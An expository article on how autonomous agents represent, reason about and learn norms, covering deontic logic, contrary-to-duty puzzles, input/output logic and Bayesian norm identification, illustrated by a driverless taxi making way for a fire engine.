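# When autonomous agents should break rules, and how they learn them

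## What is a norm, and what counts as breaking one?

An autonomous agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on its own towards a goal. Examples include driverless cars and language-model programs that book travel or write and run code for a user. These agents work among people, who live by norms. A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits members of a group to do something, and that they are able to break. Researchers in computer science, law and philosophy study how machines can represent, learn and follow norms, and when they should break them.

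Suppose a driverless taxi is in slow traffic on a narrow street when a fire engine comes up behind it with its siren on. The fire engine cannot pass unless the taxi puts two wheels over the kerb, but traffic law forbids the taxi to drive on the pavement. Many human drivers would mount the kerb without much thought. Whether the taxi may do the same is a separate question from whether it would then be breaking the law or acting under an exception to it, though people tend to confuse the two in everyday speech.

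### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

An obligation requires an agent to do something, a prohibition requires it not to, and a permission leaves it free to. Deontic logic, the logic of these notions, usually defines each in terms of the others. Alcaraz (2026) lists the standard equivalences in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis on machines that learn to follow norms. Forbidding a taxi to drive on the pavement is the same as obliging it to stay off, and the taxi is permitted to drive there exactly when it has no obligation to stay off. Permissions are harder to handle in software than these equivalences suggest. A programmer can write an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint on what the agent does, but Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, doubt that this works for a permission, such as permission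 to use a resource under an access-control system.

Some norms, which philosophers call constitutive norms, settle what counts as what rather than regulating conduct directly. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) gives the example of an electric bike, which normally counts as a bike under Dutch traffic law. A duty to wear a helmet can depend on that classification. Before the taxi can apply its prohibition, it needs a constitutive norm to settle whether a paved forecourt or a lowered kerb counts as pavement.

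An institution is the body or mechanism that issues, monitors and enforces a system's norms. Examples include a parliament with its police and courts, and an online marketplace operator who writes the trading rules and suspends cheats' accounts. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm or a reward for keeping one, such as a fine, a disapproving look or a bonus.

### Legal, social and moral norms

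People on a crowded pavement often keep to the right, which may be a convention rather than a norm. Mellema and colleagues use the philosopher David Lewis's definition, under which a pattern of behaviour is a convention in a population if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, everyone prefers to conform provided the others do, and all of this is common knowledge. A convention doesn't need to be enforced. On the pavement, the prospect of bumping into people is enough to deter someone from walking on the left.

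Breaking a norm may cost the offender nothing directly, so the cost has to come from other people or from conscience. Mellema and colleagues separate three kinds of norm by where they get their force:

- A legal norm has an authority behind it, which can fine or otherwise punish, and it holds however many people ignore it.
- A social norm depends on a practice that people believe to exist around them. Other members of the group enforce it directly, mostly by thinking less of the offender.
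- A moral norm comes from an agent's own values. A person can hold one that nobody nearby shares, and will still judge the neighbours by it.

These kinds overlap, and a rule can change from one to another. When the Netherlands raised the limit on some highways from 120 to 130 km/h, many drivers at first kept to 120 out of habit. The scheme is based on everyday examples like this, not on measurement, and its map of how one kind of rule grows out of another is meant only as a tool for thinking. It is still useful for the taxi case. The ban on pavement driving is a legal norm, but pedestrians would also glare at a car beside them, and many drivers would think it wrong to put walkers at risk. A legal clause in favour of fire engines would settle the legal question but would not change the pedestrians' disapproval or the drivers' moral objection.

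The word "norm" also covers both what people commonly do, which social psychologists call a descriptive norm, and what they commonly approve of, which they call an injunctive norm. If most cars on a road go ten over the limit, the descriptive norm is to speed, while the injunctive norm may still be to keep to the limit. A descriptive norm alone is not a norm in the sense defined at the start, because common behaviour does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it.

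The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains that, in the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people's preference for following a social norm is conditional on two beliefs. They must believe that others will follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). For example, a traveller might queue at a taxi rank because she sees other people queueing and assumes they would disapprove if she pushed in. If she believed that everybody there pushed in, or that nobody minded, the account predicts that she would stop queueing, even if her own opinion of queue-jumpers had not changed. If she were following a moral norm instead, she would queue whatever the others did or thought.

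Some older findings cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fit this picture. In a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur, discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, and less on what they personally thought right. In a set of interviews, every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. A norm can therefore persist after most people have stopped privately supporting it, as long as they misjudge what others think. The same article describes the wider evidence linking people's normative beliefs to their actions as mixed, partly because many studies did not separate people's own views from their guesses about everyone else's.

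Bicchieri's account also explains why we can't infer norms from behaviour alone. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do it whether or not others did, so it isn't a social norm. Conversely, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a people then close to starvation, hunted alone to avoid having to share a kill. An observer would have seen hardly any sharing, even though the Ik hunted alone because they had a norm of sharing. An agent that inferred norms by counting what people do would mistake toothbrushing for a norm and miss the norm of sharing.

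### Regimentation and enforcement

A school that wants no cars parked in front of its gate can put up a sign and have a warden fine offenders, or it can put a barrier around the parking space. The barrier, an example from Mellema and colleagues, is regimentation, which makes a forbidden action impossible instead of punishing it. Fining drivers is enforcement, which leaves the action possible, so somebody has to watch for breaches and respond to them.

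The taxi's maker faces the same choice. It can delete every path that touches the pavement from the set that the planning software considers, so that the taxi never chooses to mount a kerb. Or it can leave those paths in, mark them as forbidden, and let the software weigh the prohibition against whatever else is at stake. Deleting the paths means that nobody needs to catch the taxi, and no pedestrian has to be hurt, before the rule takes effect. But a taxi regimented in this way cannot mount the kerb even to let a fire engine pass.

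In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) make a practical and a conceptual objection to regimentation, which limits an agent to pre-approved actions. Their main practical objection is that regimentation suits limited and predictable environments, but an agent on a real road will meet situations that no designer foresaw and be unable to adapt. Their conceptual objection, which they trace to Jones and Sergot (1992) and Governatori (2015), is that a rule an agent cannot break is not a norm, because the agent can only comply or stay out of the system altogether. Such a rule is closer to a rule of a game, in the sense that a player who slides a bishop straight up the board is no longer playing chess.

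The objection rests on a gap between the ideal and the actual. A later version of Jones and Sergot's paper, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), argues that one needs deontic logic as soon as one has to state explicitly the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. If the two never differed, a plain description of the system would be enough, and the word "ought" would add nothing. Jones and Sergot work through the library regulations at Imperial College. A library's rule about fines for late books, for example, would have no use if no book could ever be late.

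Engineers have their own reason to care about this. Boella and colleagues quote Meyer and Wieringa's 1993 complaint that system specifications often just rule out illegal behaviour, which leaves open what should happen when it occurs anyway. For example, if a taxi's designers assumed that it could never be on the pavement, they will have given it no instructions for getting off after a skid.

Part of the dispute is about words. Mellema and colleagues use the term "regimented norms", and it matters little whether engineers do too. Bench-Capon and Modgil also mention Kant's view that an act in line with the law has moral worth only if the agent does it for the sake of the law. They agree that doing right earns no praise when doing wrong was impossible, but they allow that moral worth may not matter in a machine as long as it conforms. The conceptual argument alone therefore gives a manufacturer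 little reason to change its design. Unforeseen cases do give it a reason, because a fixed rule then produces outcomes that its writers would not have wanted.

Regimentation can constrain people as well as machines. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) reports a concern raised by Marija Slavkovik, a computer scientist at the University of Bergen, and her co-authors that digitizing an environment may remove the ability to disobey from everyone in it, including humans, and with it the possibility of civil disobedience. If a city could switch off any car that crossed a kerb, human drivers could not make way for the fire engine either.

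The view that norms can be broken became part of the definition of a research field, normative multi-agent systems. Such a system is a group of agents regulated by norms that can be communicated, monitored, enforced and changed. Logicians had worked on the logic of obligation, called deontic logic, since the 1950s, and by the early 1990s computer scientists were applying it to legal texts and system specifications. In April 2005 Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen organised a symposium called NorMAS, which brought that work together with sociology and research on software agents. In the introduction they published a year later, they treat norms as soft constraints, and their definition requires that agents can decide whether to follow them. Further meetings followed every year or two, but researchers never fully settled on one definition, and Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2013) still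 discuss three versions in *Norms in MAS*.

### Violations, exceptions and refusals

If the taxi is able to break the rule, there are several ways it might end up on the pavement or refuse to go there.

| Term | What happens | Is the pavement rule broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | The taxi skids on ice and ends up on the pavement | Yes, by accident |
| Disobedience | The taxi cuts across the pavement to save its passenger two minutes | Yes, on purpose |
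| Justified violation | The taxi mounts the kerb for the fire engine, and the danger to life outweighs the rule | Yes, on purpose and for a sufficient reason |
| Exception | The taxi mounts the kerb for the fire engine, and the traffic code lifts the ban in such cases | No, because the rule does not apply |
| Non-compliance | The passenger orders the taxi onto the pavement to get round a queue, and it refuses | No, the taxi declines an order |

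Disobedience means any intentional violation of a norm, whatever the reason, so it includes justified violations as well as selfish shortcuts. The term doesn't imply blame. Calling an act disobedience doesn't settle the ethical question of whether, for example, a danger to life outweighs the rule.

Exceptions and justified violations are the easiest pair to confuse because the agent's behaviour is the same in both cases and only the norm differs. Deontic logicians disagree over how to distinguish them. Alcaraz describes an agent that has an obligation but also has permission to do the opposite in certain circumstances. When those circumstances arise and the agent uses the permission, some logicians hold that the obligation still stands, so the agent has committed one violation in a less than ideal world. Others, among whom Alcaraz counts Sergot and Prakken, say that the circumstances create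 an exception and the agent has violated nothing. Outside deontic logic, some authors use "exception" for what the table calls a justified violation. Alcaraz calls a situation exceptional when it meets criteria that make following the norm less relevant, and the fire engine's situation could meet that test even if the traffic code had no clause covering it.

If the taxi acted under an exception, it has done nothing that needs excusing, whereas if it committed a justified violation, the rule was in force throughout. In the second case, the police may still send a fine, and the taxi may come under a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises because another obligation has been broken. Having mounted the kerb, it should drive slowly, watch for pedestrians and leave as soon as the engine has passed. If a machine could treat every good reason as an exception, its records would never show a violation,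 and its operator would have nothing to review.

Non-compliance concerns orders, which come from a user or operator rather than from the group. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, use the term for a machine's refusal of an explicit command, and they distinguish deliberate refusal from malfunction. In an example close to the running case, a passenger tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, pointing out that the street is empty and has no cameras or police. The taxi refuses because the turn would still be illegal, so it disobeys its user in order to keep a norm. Other refusals they list involve no breach of a norm by either the user or the machine, as when a household robot does not fetch a sandwich because its battery is flat. Alcaraz uses "non-compliance" differently, to mean failing to do what a norm demands, even when an exception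 has defeated that norm.

An agent can also refuse an order and break a rule in the same act. Suppose the passenger, worried about the wheels, tells the taxi to stay where it is, but the taxi mounts the kerb anyway to make way for the fire engine. A good reason for breaking the traffic rule does not necessarily justify overruling the passenger.

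## How can a rule be written so that breaking it makes sense?

An autonomous taxi's software needs to keep the rule against driving on the pavement in force even after the taxi breaks it. If a programmer stores the rule as a fact, "the taxi is off the pavement", the program will hold both that statement and its negation once a wheel crosses the kerb. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement.

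### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic avoids the clash by putting an operator in front of the statement. O A means "it ought to be that A", and A itself can still be false. Written with O as the basic operator and ¬ for "not", as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the equivalences between obligation, permission and prohibition become two definitions:

- P A ("A is permitted") is short for ¬O¬A.
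- F A ("A is forbidden") is short for O¬A.

Versions of these definitions go back to Ockham and Leibniz, but the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. He modeled it on the logic of necessity, replacing "necessarily" with "ought", but an obligation, unlike a necessary truth, can go unfulfilled.

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds a few principles to ordinary logic. Two of them matter here, with → for "if ... then":

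- O(A → B) → (O A → O B). If it ought to be that A brings B with it, and A ought to hold, then B ought to hold.
- O A → ¬O¬A. If A ought to hold, then it is not the case that its opposite ought to hold too. This axiom excludes conflicting obligations.

Logicians interpret the operators using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is ideal if everything obligatory in our world happens there. A is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. The theory assumes that there is always at least one ideal world, which implies the axiom against conflicts. If A and ¬A were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that world, which is impossible.

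On this reading, the taxi can break its rule without contradiction. The rule says that the taxi stays off the pavement in every ideal world, and our world, where it has two wheels over the kerb, is not ideal. The reading runs into problems when we use it to decide what the taxi should do next.

### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man whose neighbours need help. Let g stand for "he goes to help them" and t for "he tells them he is coming".

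| Sentence | In symbols |
|---|---|
| He ought to go. | O g |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. | O(g → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. | ¬g → O¬t |
| He does not go. | ¬g |

The English sentences describe an ordinary situation, and none of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic, however, they produce a contradiction:

1. O g and O(g → t) give O t. He ought to tell them.
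2. ¬g and ¬g → O¬t give O¬t. He ought not to tell them.
3. O t gives ¬O¬t, by the axiom against conflicts, and this contradicts step 2.

The two conditional sentences have different forms in the table, and giving them the same form makes one of them redundant. If both conditionals go inside the operator, "if he does not go, he ought not to tell them" becomes O(¬g → ¬t), which already follows from O g. He goes in every ideal world, so the condition "he does not go" is false there, which makes the conditional trivially true. O(¬g → t) follows in the same way, so the formula gives him no guidance. If both conditionals go outside the operator, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" becomes g → O t. This follows from the fact that he stays at home, because the "if ... then" of classical logic is true whenever its condition is false.

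Another quick remedy is to drop the axiom that duties cannot conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives several reasons why few people accept this. The man would still have both a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, though the English sentences don't imply this conflict. The remaining principles would also imply, from that one conflict, that everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

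Deleting the axiom also leaves a problem called the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you promise to meet a friend on Friday, and you ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't turn up. Once you have missed the meeting, the logic combines your duty to keep the promise and your duty to apologise into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. A taxi programmed with this logic would similarly have a single duty to stay off the pavement and report having driven on it.

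The theory's underlying fault is that it sorts worlds into only two kinds, ideal and non-ideal. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that a contrary-to-duty obligation applies only in a world where something has already gone wrong. Fulfilling it leads to a better world than ignoring it would, but still not to an ideal one. The theory can't express this difference because it classes both outcomes as non-ideal.

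A logic for agents therefore has to handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) argue that autonomous agents can decide to violate a norm, so they need to reason about what happens when they do. Broersen and colleagues also call "standard deontic logic" a misnomer now, because logicians no longer treat it as the standard.

### Ranking worlds from better to worse

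One repair ranks worlds by how good they are, instead of sorting them into two kinds, and treats every obligation as conditional. In the logician Bengt Hansson's 1969 version, O(B|A) means "if A, then B ought to hold". It is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. An unconditional duty is the special case in which A is trivially true.

Chisholm's sentences no longer contradict each other. In the best worlds, the man goes and tells his neighbours he is coming. Among the worlds where he stays at home, those where he keeps quiet are better than those where he says he is coming. So he ought to go, he ought to tell them if he goes, and he ought to keep quiet if he does not go.

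The drawback is that the agent can no longer derive a duty from the facts. The man stays at home, and O(¬t|¬g) is true, but O¬t does not follow, because in the best worlds overall he goes and tells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the central challenge for the approach, since it is unclear what use a conditional duty is if nobody can ever derive a plain duty from it.

James Forrester showed in 1984 that allowing the step without restriction has its own problems. His example is the rule that if someone is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If the fact that he will kill her were enough, he would have a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her. Many logicians therefore allow the step only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This restriction is sensible for the taxi. While the taxi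 is still in the road, its duty is to stay there. Once it has crossed the kerb, nothing can undo the crossing, and the duty to report follows.

The hard part is then deciding what counts as settled. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed in 2002 that an agent's decisions can settle a matter, and they separated the agent's actual duties from its ideal ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who has decided to break a promise can still change his mind, so his duty to keep it should not lapse. On Carmo and Jones's account, a taxi would lose its actual duty to stay off the pavement once its planner had chosen to drive there, even if it had not yet turned the wheel.

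Rankings also give wrong results when a rule has an exception. The philosopher John Horty gives the example of an etiquette that forbids eating with your fingers but requires it if you are served asparagus. In the best worlds, nobody eats with their fingers. Since everybody does so in the best worlds with asparagus, the best worlds must contain no asparagus, which implies that nobody ought to serve it to you. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. By the same reasoning, a traffic code that banned driving on the pavement but required cars to mount the kerb for fire engines would imply that no fire engine ought to be waiting behind the taxi.

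### Rules that give way to other rules

Defeasible deontic logics handle exceptions by letting an agent withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. Suppose Horty's etiquette book also has a rule to put your napkin on your lap. A sensible guest who is served asparagus drops the rule against eating with fingers but keeps the napkin rule. General rules still apply in special cases unless a more specific rule conflicts with them.

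Parent gives a precise test for when one obligation overrides another. The specific rule overrides the general one if all of these hold:

- Given the known facts, nobody could do what both rules require.
- The condition of the specific rule is strictly narrower than that of the general rule.
- What the general rule requires is compatible with the condition of the specific rule.

The last clause, which Parent takes from Tan and van der Torre (1995), keeps contrary-to-duty obligations from being treated as exceptions. "If you kill, kill gently" conflicts with "do not kill" and has a narrower condition, so without the clause it would cancel the ban on killing. But not killing is incompatible with the condition "you kill", so this rule fails the test and the ban stands. The asparagus rule passes because a guest served asparagus can still avoid eating it with his fingers.

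This test ranks rules only by how specific they are, which does not settle every conflict. In a case that goes back to Plato, a man has agreed to meet a friend for lunch, but his child starts choking and needs to go to hospital. Neither duty is a special case of the other. The duty to the child takes priority because it is more important. Several logics add a priority relation between norms to handle such cases, but someone still has to set the priorities, because the logic does not determine them.

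A more serious problem for an agent that has to account for itself is that a rule can disappear when it should still apply and count as broken. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot discussed this in 1996 using a regulation that a holiday cottage must have no fence. In some defeasible logics, the duty to have no fence disappears once somebody puts one up, so the system cannot represent the violation. Parent calls this the drowning effect and notes that it interferes with checking compliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to Daniel Bonevac's defeasible treatment of broken promises, because a person who fails to turn up on Friday as promised has violated a duty that no other duty has overridden.

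Parent's own system tries to avoid both the drowning effect and the prohibited exception by ranking worlds twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal they are. A dinner can then be unusual without being bad. The system does not count a general duty as violated when the agent follows a more specific duty that overrides it, so it rates the guest who eats asparagus with his fingers as highly as the guest who has no asparagus and uses a fork. However, the designer has to supply a second set of rules about what normally happens.

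### Norms as pairs of condition and consequence

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, writes a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that if a is the case, x ought to be. The agent puts in the facts of its situation, and the system returns the duties that those facts trigger. Because the pair is not a statement that can be true or false, a fact cannot contradict it. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) gives the example of an unconditional norm against killing. If someone has killed, the system still returns "do not kill", whereas the same rule written as an if-then statement would make the set of statements inconsistent.

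Chisholm's rules become three pairs: (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. The input is ¬g, the fact that the man is not going. In the versions of the logic that feed duties back in as further input, the first pair gives g, which triggers t, while ¬g triggers ¬t, so the output is contradictory. In 2001, Makinson and van der Torre dealt with this by adding a constraint that keeps only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Here the constraint rules out (⊤, g) but allows the other two pairs. The only duty left is ¬t, so the man ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

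Sometimes several such sets are equally large. If someone has promised Jones to come to a meeting and promised Smith to stay away, the system can keep either promise but not both. A credulous reasoner reports the duties from every surviving set, which here means both, while a skeptical reasoner reports only the duties that all the sets share, which here means neither.

The format suits legal texts, and a knowledge base called DAPRECO uses a variant of it to encode much of the European Union's data protection regulation. Steen has also written a program, *rio*, that returns a finite summary of all the duties in force in a situation. Earlier tools could only check whether a given duty was in force, so an agent in an unfamiliar situation would have had to guess which duties to check and might have missed an important one.

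In the worst case, reasoning with the constraint is harder than ordinary satisfiability problems, which are already difficult, and it has no known proof theory. It is also unclear how to combine the format with logics of belief and action, or how to write a sentence such as "it is permissible that this be obligatory". For an agent that keeps records, the biggest drawback is that the output can omit a duty that is still in force in principle, as it omits the duty to go in Chisholm's case. A taxi that stored only the output would have a record that it had to report something, but not of which rule it had broken.

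### "Counts as" rules and the norm record

One way to keep track of the broken rule is to record the violation as a separate fact. This requires a "counts as" rule, the usual form of constitutive norms, such as those that decide whether an electric bike counts as a bike. The philosopher John Searle gave the pattern in 1969 as "X counts as Y in context C". Balke and colleagues use money as an example. Centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money, later some people's promissory notes did too, and today most money exists only as data in a computer.

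In the 1950s the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining "A is obligatory" as "if A fails, then necessarily a sanction is due". Davide Grossi's 2007 thesis, which Broersen and colleagues summarise, restates the idea with a "counts as" rule: A is obligatory when ¬A counts as a violation. A violation differs from a sanction, since a driver who speeds past a broken camera has violated the limit but will pay nothing. Once the system has a symbol for "violation", other norms can use it as a condition.

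In a working system, the record of a norm needs six fields: the addressee who must comply, the condition under which the norm applies, its content, a deadline, the sanction for a breach, and the repair the offender then owes (the contrary-to-duty obligation).

Some of these fields require care to fill in. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish norms about states (the taxi is on the pavement), about actions (the taxi crosses the kerb) and about patterns of behaviour over time. They warn that richer norms make it harder to verify that a system meets its objectives.

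A duty to report a violation needs a deadline. Without one, the taxi could put off the report every day, and no one could ever prove a breach from its logs. The designer can express the deadline with temporal logic's "until" operator. Let v stand for "a violation has occurred", r for "the taxi reports it" and d for "the deadline passes". The designer can then require that whenever v holds, d stays false until r is true.

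### The fire engine encoded twice

Let k stand for "the taxi is on the pavement" and e for "a fire engine cannot otherwise get past". Here are two ways to record the ban. The details of the penalty and the report are invented.

| Field | Ban with an exception | Ban without an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Every car | Every car |
| Condition | ¬e | ⊤ (always) |
| Content | ¬k | ¬k |
| Deadline | At every moment the condition holds | At every moment |
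| Sanction | A fine | A fine |
| Repair | After a violation, report within a day | After a violation, report within a day |

The two bans differ only in their condition, which also determines what counts as a violation. Under the ban with an exception, being on the pavement is a violation only when no fire engine needs the space, so k and ¬e together give v. Under the ban without an exception, being on the pavement is always a violation, so k alone gives v.

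Suppose both systems receive the same facts, k and e. In the system with the exception, the condition ¬e is false, so the ban does not apply and v does not follow. The duty to report depends on v, so it does not arise either. In the system without the exception, v follows from k, and the pair (v, r) gives a duty to report. The constraint discards the ban from the output because the taxi is already on the pavement, but v stays on the record to show that the taxi broke the ban.

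The condition of each follow-up duty matters too. If the designer wrote the duty to report as (k, r), the taxi would have to report every visit to the pavement, lawful or not. But a duty to drive at walking pace should have k as its condition, since pedestrians need protection even when the traffic code allows the taxi on the pavement.

Both records deliberately leave out the danger to life that justifies the violation. Suppose the designer added it to the code as a further obligation, "if a fire engine cannot otherwise get past, mount the kerb". This obligation conflicts with the ban, its condition is narrower, and staying off the pavement is compatible with a fire engine waiting behind. By Parent's test it therefore overrides the ban, so the justified violation becomes an exception and the taxi no longer has a duty to report it. To keep the violation on record, the designer has to let the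 danger to life affect the taxi's choice of action without writing it into the code. Value-based argumentation, which compares actions by the values they promote, is one method for making that choice, and agent architectures such as BOID, which derives goals from beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, include this step in the agent's reasoning.

The logic does not determine which of the two records to use. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) notes that a case which looks like a violation can also be read as an exception, that the two readings call for opposite priorities, and that input/output logic needs a mechanism to handle both. For the taxi, whoever writes the traffic code must choose, and the choice still matters after the emergency. Once the fire engine has passed, e becomes false. A taxi that was relying on the exception commits its first violation if it stays on the pavement,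 and from then on it has to report as well.

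## How can an agent work out a community's norms?

A driverless taxi can store the whole traffic code before its first trip, but it still has to work out things the code doesn't cover, such as where people expect to be picked up outside the station and whether local drivers let one car merge at a time. Norm recognition means coming to believe that a norm is in force in a community, and accepting the norm is a further step. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) lists reasons why an agent can't count on being told the norms. Some are implicit, the newcomer and the locals may have no shared vocabulary, and a malicious agent may lie. The agent therefore has to infer norms from how others behave and how they react when someone behaves differently.

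### Counting behaviour and mining punishments

The simplest approach is to count how often people do something. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) describe an earlier method that treats behaviour A as a norm if it is more common than behaviour B in the same situation. The agent can also count commands and remarks about how people ought to act, but it must already know how to interpret them. Counting alone has the fault described earlier, because it treats toothbrushing as a norm and misses the Ik's norm of sharing.

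In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013), Tony Savarimuthu, a computer scientist at the University of Otago, and his colleagues describe an agent that looks for punishments instead. It watches others interact and searches its record with association rule mining, a technique for finding events that regularly occur together. The agent has to be able to recognise a punishment, such as shouting, and then looks for what tends to come before it. If people in a park regularly shout after someone drops litter, "do not drop litter" becomes a candidate norm.

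Obligations are harder to mine because the punishment is for something that did not happen. Suppose a waiter shouts at a customer who has ordered, eaten, paid and got up to leave. Nothing in the record of that visit points to the missing tip, so the agent has to compare it with visits that ended without shouting. Savarimuthu's agents identified the tipping norm in simulations of a restaurant. However, the method has little data to learn from in a community where nearly everyone complies and nobody is punished.

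### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

Other methods learn norms from compliance. Cranefield and colleagues summarise one that Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi proposed in 2013. The observer works out where each agent is trying to go, then notes which states the agents always pass through and which they always avoid on the way. If drivers heading for the station never use the bus lane, although it would get them there sooner, the lane is probably off limits. The basic version works poorly when agents violate norms, and an extension that handles violations needs too much memory to be practical.

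Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses similar evidence. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes and penalising others. The inverse constrained version infers hidden constraints from demonstrations by experts who keep to them (Scobee and Sastry, 2019; Malik and colleagues, 2021; both cited in *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A taxi company could apply it to recordings of careful drivers. But a constraint is not necessarily a norm, since the drivers may avoid a lane because it floods. Recordings of compliant driving don't show how people react to a violation, which could settle the question.

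### A worked example

Bayesian methods can combine both kinds of evidence. The agent starts with a degree of belief that a norm exists and revises it after each observation. The revision is easiest to write in odds, the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the norm exists ÷ probability of the observation if it does not)

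Suppose a taxi arrives in a city with a lane that may be reserved for buses. The numbers in this example are invented. The taxi gives the norm "keep out of the bus lane" a prior probability of 0.1, so the odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. It assumes drivers stay out with probability 0.95 if the norm exists and 0.5 if it doesn't.

| What the taxi sees | Probability if the norm exists | Probability if not | New odds | Belief in the norm |
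|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Five drivers stay out | 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 | 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| A sixth driver enters | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Other drivers honk at the sixth | 0.6 | 0.02 | 8.25 | 0.89 |

After five drivers comply, one violation reverses most of the rise in the taxi's belief in the norm. The honking then raises that belief above its level before the violation, because people rarely honk at a driver for using a lane that is open to everyone. If nobody had honked, the probabilities in the last row would have been 0.4 and 0.98, and the belief would have fallen to about 0.10, where it started.

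The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. The figure of 0.5 is an assumption about what drivers would do without a norm, which the taxi has never observed. The taxi also needs a prior. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, suggest that a language model could supply one, since it is trained on a great deal of text about how people behave.

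### Bayesian norm identification

Cranefield and colleagues apply this kind of updating to agents moving through a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. The observer sees another agent's path and any punishment signals along the way. It considers every norm that a small formal language can express, such as "never visit node n" or "after node c, go next to node n". After each observation, it updates the odds of each candidate norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms.

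The agent doesn't compare candidate norms directly, because different norms can have the same effect. For example, if the only routes from a to d go through b or c, a ban on going from a to b has the same effect as a duty to go from a to c. The agent couldn't tell which norm applied, however many trips from a to d it observed.

The observer has to know the other agents' goals and the plans open to them. It also needs probabilities for punishment, both for norm violations and for unrelated reasons. The experiments assume that somebody notices a violation 99% of the time and then punishes it 99% of the time, and that a punishment for private reasons follows 1% of steps. With those settings, a punishment after a step that would violate a suspected norm multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98. If no punishment follows, the odds are divided by about 50.

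That second figure shows how much the method depends on violations being reliably punished. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, warn that an unpunished action may still violate a norm that nobody is enforcing. In the bus lane example, if drivers honked at only 5% of violations, silence would lower the taxi's belief only from 0.22 to 0.21.

The tests measured behaviour because an agent can follow a norm correctly even if it words the norm differently. Precision was the share of the agent's own journeys that broke no norm, and recall was the share of permitted plans that the agent treated as available. After 20 observations in a society where agents broke norms 1% of the time, the Bayesian agent scored 65% on precision and 96% on recall. The mining method scored 45% and 5%, and plan recognition scored zero on both. At a violation rate of 30%,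 the Bayesian agent scored 67% and 85%, and the mining method scored 5% and 1%.

The test may have favored the Bayesian method. The simulated agents chose their plans by the procedure that the Bayesian observer assumed, and the norms were written in the observer's own language, which Cranefield and colleagues concede may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. They suggest that these methods did badly because they inferred many more norms and so ruled out plans that the actual norms allowed. This explanation fits plan recognition, which inferred about 27 norms to the Bayesian method's 18, but not the mining method, which inferred fewer.

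The precision scores also mean that about a third of the Bayesian agent's journeys still broke a norm. In their 2015 abstract, Cranefield and colleagues report better results, with a best-case F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.95 in a graph with almost 2,000 possible norms.

### Bayesian rule induction in Markov games

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a richer setting called a Markov game, in which several agents act at once, their actions change a shared environment, and each agent gets its own rewards. Their agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Norms either forbid an action, such as taking apples from someone else's territory, or require one by a deadline. For example, an agent in the cleaner role must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

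The learner knows what the others want and assumes that they all know and share the same norms. For each candidate norm, it works out how good every available action would be for another agent if that norm were in force, and assumes that agents choose better actions exponentially more often. A norm makes violations less attractive, so the learner expects fewer of them if the norm exists. This is a principled answer to the problem of the missing 0.5, because the learner uses what others want to calculate what they would do without the norm. A driver who avoids a lane is therefore evidence of a rule only if the lane would have been useful to them, for example as a quicker route.

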